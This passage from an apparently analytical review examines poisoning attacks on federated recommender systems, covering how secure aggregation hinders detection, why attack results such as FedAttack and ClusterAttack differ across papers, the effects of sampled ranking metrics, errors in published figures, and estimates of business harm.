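In a common method, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have gradients of −1.0, −0.7 and 5.0, and the third client is malicious. The first and second agree on 12, the first and third on 4, and the second and third on 7.

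| Client | True gradient | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.0 | +12 − 4 | 7.0 |
| Second | −0.7 | −12 + 7 | −5.7 |
| Third (malicious) | 5.0 | +4 − 7 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |

The masks cancel, so the total is correct. But the malicious gradient, which was by far the furthest from zero, is the closest to zero after masking. The median of the masked values, 2.0, is meaningless.

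The conflict between privacy and detection affects all federated learning. In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo acknowledge that secure aggregation makes malicious clients harder to detect, and propose a privacy-preserving way to detect misbehaviour. Their work concerns federated learning in general, so it doesn't show how well such a method would work on a recommender's varied and sparse updates.

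As a compromise, a server could split 50 clients into ten groups of five and apply secure aggregation within each group. It could then compare the ten totals and discard a suspicious one. If that group contained one attacker, the server would also lose four honest updates. Combining the attacker's update with four others would also make it harder to detect, and a total over five clients would reveal more about each user than a total over all 50.

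Privacy measures can also prevent the server from tracking clients' behaviour over time. Wu and colleagues tried to identify malicious gradients rather than malicious clients, because a federated system may hide who sent each update. This gives up potentially useful evidence. In the film experiments of Yu and colleagues, the server draws 50 of 6,040 clients in each of 6,000 rounds, so it receives about 50 updates from each client. If 45 of a client's updates looked slightly odd, that would be much stronger grounds for suspicion than one odd update.

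Norm bounding is easier to combine with secure aggregation because it doesn't require comparing clients' updates. Each device can shorten its own update before masking it, as in Apple's system. But an attacker who has rewritten the software can skip that step unless the server requires a cryptographic proof that the masked update is short enough.

Defences that change only how honest clients train can work under secure aggregation, because the server doesn't need to see individual updates. The penalties proposed by Zhang, Li and colleagues are one example, but they address attacks that promote items. UNION has been tested on untargeted attacks, and its contrastive half would also work under secure aggregation, since honest clients would still push item embeddings apart. However, the server could no longer filter out malicious updates, and all the reported results for UNION include that filter.

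## Why the same attack scores differently in different papers

FedAttack lowered the hit rate of a film recommender by 8% when Wu and colleagues introduced it, and by 5% when Yu and colleagues repeated it with the same share of malicious clients. The gap is much wider for ClusterAttack. It lowered the hit rate of a film recommender by 31% in tests by Yu and colleagues, who designed it, but by only 3% in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who report using three times as large a share of malicious clients.

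### The results side by side

The table shows the relative change in accuracy without a defence, calculated from the published scores. The news column uses the AUC of NRMS on MIND, and the other columns use HR@5.

| Attack | Wu and colleagues: films, 1% | Yu and colleagues: films, 1% | Yi and colleagues: news, 1% | Zhang and colleagues: films, 3% | Zhang and colleagues: games, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
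| FedAttack | −8.1% | −5.4% | −0.1% | −2.1% | −16.3% |
| ClusterAttack | – | −30.9% | – | −2.8% | −25.6% |
| UA-FedRec | – | – | −16.4% | – | – |
| Spattack, most damaging version | – | – | – | −70.9% | −97.6% |
| LIE | −1.5% | −8.2% | −10.8% | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Fang | −2.2% | −14.4% | −5.7% | −9.4% | −95.1% |

In every column, the paper's own attack does the most damage. Some of that advantage is probably real progress, since each new attack competes with older ones. But researchers also know their own method best and have little reason to spend weeks tuning a rival's.

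The order of the older attacks also changes between papers. FedAttack did almost four times as much damage as Fang in one paper, but Fang did almost three times as much as FedAttack in another. Both papers use MovieLens-1M, 1% malicious clients and the Adam optimizer, and both rank every film. They differ in the recommender, the number of clients per round and possibly the strength of the older attacks. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker using Fang has to find a suitable noise level by trial and error, so two teams can easily end up with different versions of it.

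A percentage loss also depends on the hit rate before the attack. FedAttack caused a smaller percentage loss in the tests by Yu and colleagues than in those by Wu and colleagues, but it removed more hits, 19 per 10,000 users compared with 11.

### What counts as a hit

Zhang and colleagues rank each hidden item against 100 random ones because ranking it against the whole catalogue takes longer. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, explain what this does to the score. If the hidden item's true rank is r among n items, each sampled item has a probability of

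(r − 1)/(n − 1)

of ranking above it. The hidden item makes the sampled top five if at most four of the 100 do so.

The next table applies this to a film user with 3,541 candidates, which is about the average for MovieLens-1M.

| True rank of the hidden film | Hit when ranking all films | Chance of a hit with 100 sampled films |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 100% |
| 50 | No | 99% |
| 100 | No | 85% |
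| 200 | No | 33% |
| 500 | No | 0.1% |

Sampled HR@5 measures roughly whether an item is in the top 5% of the catalogue. It hardly changes when an attack pushes a film from rank 3 to rank 50, even though this removes the film from the user's screen. Pushing a film from rank 100 to rank 500 greatly lowers the score, although the user would never have seen the film at either rank.

The difference in scoring could explain much of the gap between the two ClusterAttack results. The attack makes neighbouring films hard to tell apart, which may reorder the top of a list but leave most good films in its upper part. The loss Fang causes on films shrinks much less between the two papers, from 14% to 9%, as expected if Fang moves films further in the list. But none of the four papers scores the same attacked model both ways, so this explanation is an inference.

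Ranking the relevant item against a sample of items, rather than all of them, can reverse a comparison between recommenders. Krichene and Rendle showed this for ordinary recommenders, using an example with five users and 10,000 items. Recommender A ranks the relevant item 100th for every user, while recommender C ranks it 2nd for one user and below 200th for the others. When all items are ranked, A has no hits in the top ten and C has one. Against 99 sampled items, A scores a perfect 1.0 and C about 0.57. On MovieLens data, they found that sampled measures could make the worst recommender look like the best, however often they repeated the sampling.

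Krichene and Rendle suggest estimating the true rank before calculating the score:

estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1) × (sampled rank − 1)/m

where m is the number of sampled items. For the film user, a sampled rank of 1 gives an estimate of 1, and a sampled rank of 2 gives about 36. A corrected HR@5 would count only users whose hidden film beats all 100 others, and it would still confuse rank 3 with rank 20 much of the time. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this weakness at the top of the list a "blind spot" and propose better estimators. A larger sample also helps, but Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, needed about 5,000 of the 10,000 items in the example for a reliable top-ten score.

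*Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) objects to ranking only a sample of items because real recommenders rank all of them. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) advises against sampling on small datasets in particular. MovieLens-100K has 943 users and 1,682 films, so ranking every film for every user takes about 1.6 million dot products, which is trivial for a modern computer.

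### Reading the largest losses against chance

Random ranking gives an HR@5 of 5/101, or about 0.05, when the hidden item is ranked against 100 sampled items, and about 0.0014 when every film is a candidate. The same percentage loss in HR@5 can therefore leave one recommender no better than random ranking and another still far better.

| Data and ranking | HR@5 before the attack | HR@5 by chance | Loss that brings it down to chance |
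|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, 100 sampled | 0.251 | 0.050 | 80% |
| MovieLens-1M, 100 sampled | 0.312 | 0.050 | 84% |
| Steam, 100 sampled | 0.573 | 0.050 | 91% |
| MovieLens-1M, all films | 0.035 | 0.0014 | 96% |

A fairer comparison is the share of the recommender's advantage over chance that an attack removes:

(score before − score after)/(score before − chance)

Spattack's strongest version on films removes 98% of this advantage on MovieLens-100K and 84% on MovieLens-1M. On MovieLens-100K, 50 of the 943 users still have a hit, compared with the 47 expected from random lists. For ClusterAttack on MovieLens-1M, the formula gives 32% in the tests by Yu and colleagues and 3% in those by Zhang and colleagues, so allowing for chance doesn't bring the two results closer.

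On Steam, the noise version of Spattack lowers HR@5 to 0.014, or 52 hits among 3,753 users, whereas random lists would produce about 186. The attacked model systematically ranks the games people chose below games they didn't. An untrained model would score close to chance, so it doesn't match this result, although Zhang and colleagues compare some of their worst results to one.

### Other differences between the experiments

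| | Wu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Yi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders | NCF, BERT4Rec | Matrix factorization, SASRec | NRMS, LSTUR | Matrix factorization; FedGNN for Spattack only |
| Training method | Adam | Adam | FedAdam, a federated version of Adam | Plain gradient descent |
| Clients per round | 16 | 50 | 50 | All |
| Numbers per item embedding | 64 | 64 | 400 | 32 |

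The share of malicious gradients can't explain ClusterAttack's weak results in the later paper, because that share was higher than in the original tests and should have made the attack more damaging. Honest gradients for an average film, counting random negatives, outnumbered malicious ones by only about three to one in the later tests, compared with nine to one in the original ones.

The training method is a more likely cause. Suppose the combined gradient for one number in an embedding is 0.001 in every round. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves that number by 0.00001 per round, or 0.002 over 200 rounds. Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so with a learning rate of 0.002 it moves the number by about 0.002 in a single round. ClusterAttack sends small gradients that keep pointing towards the same cluster centre, and Adam amplifies gradients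 of this kind. Zhang and colleagues found that Spattack still worked with Adam, but they did not repeat the ClusterAttack test with Adam.

The later paper also used different settings for ClusterAttack. It started with one cluster and allowed at most ten, whereas Yu and colleagues started with two on film data and allowed up to 50. A single cluster may do little harm. The attack can adjust the number during training, but it had only 200 rounds to do so in the later tests, compared with up to 6,000 in the original ones. The later paper doesn't state clearly how readily the number could change, but at the original threshold of 100, it could have changed at most twice.

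LIE has a similar problem, because Zhang and colleagues shifted the honest average by only 0.1 standard deviations. In the earlier example, the attacker would send −0.60 instead of the honest average of −0.63, so LIE's small effect on film data is unsurprising.

Three of the papers test the effect of the recommender more directly by attacking two recommenders each under the same conditions. In the original film tests, the losses from ClusterAttack with matrix factorization and SASRec differed by less than 9 points, far less than the gap between the papers. The effect of the number of clients per round is harder to judge because none of these four papers varies it on its own, though research on general federated learning found that it mattered little for most attacks.

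FedAttack probably fails on news because of the type of recommender, as Yi and colleagues suggest. The choice of measure doesn't explain the failure. AUC gives the top of a list no special weight, but nDCG@5 does, and it also barely changed, from 35.05 to 34.98 for NRMS on MIND. However, Yi and colleagues mention only the items falsely labelled as disliked when they describe FedAttack. If they left out those falsely labelled as liked, they tested a weaker attack.

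All these repeat tests come from researchers presenting a rival attack. A shared benchmark would be a better guide, and general federated learning has one. *SoK* (2025) compares more than 32 attacks and defences in one open-source framework, across several training algorithms and levels of difference between clients' data. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), a thesis on ranking search results, tests untargeted data poisoning and model poisoning in a single system, with and without defences. Even a small benchmark would help for federated recommenders. Four sets of runs, testing ClusterAttack with both training methods and both kinds of ranking, would settle much of the disagreement.

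### Errors in the published figures

The largest loss FedAttack reports at a 1% share is 14% of hits, for BERT4Rec on beauty products. But nDCG@5 is higher than HR@5 in these results, which is impossible, and the loss measured by nDCG@5 is only 7%. Without these results, the losses FedAttack reports at 1% range from 7% to 10%, closer to the 5% to 7% that Yu and colleagues measured.

Some of the percentage changes that Zhang and colleagues report don't match the scores beside them. On MovieLens-100K, HR@5 rises 1.5%, from 0.2513 without an attack to 0.2550 under FedAttack, but the paper reports a 2% drop. Under ClusterAttack, HR@5 falls 2%, to 0.2461, but the paper reports a 5% drop.

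A likely cause is that the scores were calculated over different numbers of users. HR@5 is the number of users with a hit divided by the number of users counted. The score without an attack is 237/943, and Spattack's scores are also fractions of 943, the total number of users. The rival attacks' scores don't fit 943, but they all fit 894. FedAttack's is 228/894 and ClusterAttack's is 220/894. The difference of 49 users is exactly the number of malicious clients that the paper lists for a 5% share. The Steam scores follow the same pattern, with 3,556 users counted instead of 3,753, a difference of 197.

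The rival attacks seem to have taken over about 5% of existing users instead of the stated 3%, and the researchers seem to have left those users out of the average. A score of 232/894 without an attack would reproduce every HR@5 percentage printed for the rivals on MovieLens-100K. If so, the disagreement over ClusterAttack is even larger, because Yu and colleagues measured a 45% loss at 5%.

On MovieLens-1M, the four weaker attacks (label flipping, Gaussian noise, FedAttack and LIE) end up within about three hits of one another among more than 5,700 users. On Steam, each lowers performance by between 15% and 16%. Methods this different are unlikely to be equally harmful. A cause common to all the runs, such as losing the honest training data of the users who were taken over, would explain the similarity better. In that case, it is unclear how much damage the weaker attacks did themselves,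 and ClusterAttack's own contribution on Steam might be nearer 10 points than 26.

### From lost hits to lost customers

When ClusterAttack lowers HR@5 from 0.0355 to 0.0245, 110 fewer users in every 10,000 find the film they went on to watch among their top five recommendations. About 9,645 of the 10,000 had no hit before the attack, and HR@5 doesn't measure whether their lists got worse. It also counts a recommended film as a miss if the user would have loved it but never came across it. The drop in HR@5 could therefore overstate or understate how much worse the recommendations would seem to users.

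The amount of business an operator loses to an attack depends partly on how long the attack lasts. *CARVY-FL* (2026), a paper on defending federated learning in general, argues that untargeted attacks are relatively easy to detect because they lower accuracy on clean data, which leaves room for defences or retraining. This is reasonable for an image classifier whose operator has a set of test images. But the operator of a federated recommender has no user histories to test on, and would have to rely on clicks or ask devices to report their own hit rates.

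If users report honestly, about 2,500 of them would be enough to distinguish ClusterAttack's 31% loss from random variation, and about 100,000 would be enough for FedAttack's 8% loss. A service with a million active users could collect either number of reports within a day, though a new catalogue or a holiday weekend can also change the hit rate.

But malicious clients can falsify reports as easily as updates. If 1% of clients are malicious and all of them report a hit, the average under ClusterAttack becomes

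0.99 × 0.0245 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0343

The operator would see a fall of about 3% instead of 31%. Hits are so rare in a large catalogue that a few false ones can hide most of the damage. Sales or viewing totals, where the operator has them, are harder to fake, but they also depend on many things besides recommendations.

Recovery is simpler if the server has kept item embeddings from before the attack and can restore them. The user embeddings on people's devices will still have adapted to the corrupted items, so clients would need some local training before their rankings recovered fully. Unless the operator also removes the malicious clients, they can resume the attack in the next round.

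Without data from live services, any estimate of how many customers an attack would drive away is only illustrative. If a service has a million subscribers and worse recommendations raise monthly cancellations from 3% to 3.5%, it would lose an extra 5,000 subscribers a month, or about 1,200 in total if the operator restored the old model after a week. An operator could measure the real rate by giving a random group of users a deliberately weakened recommender and comparing their cancellations with those of other users.
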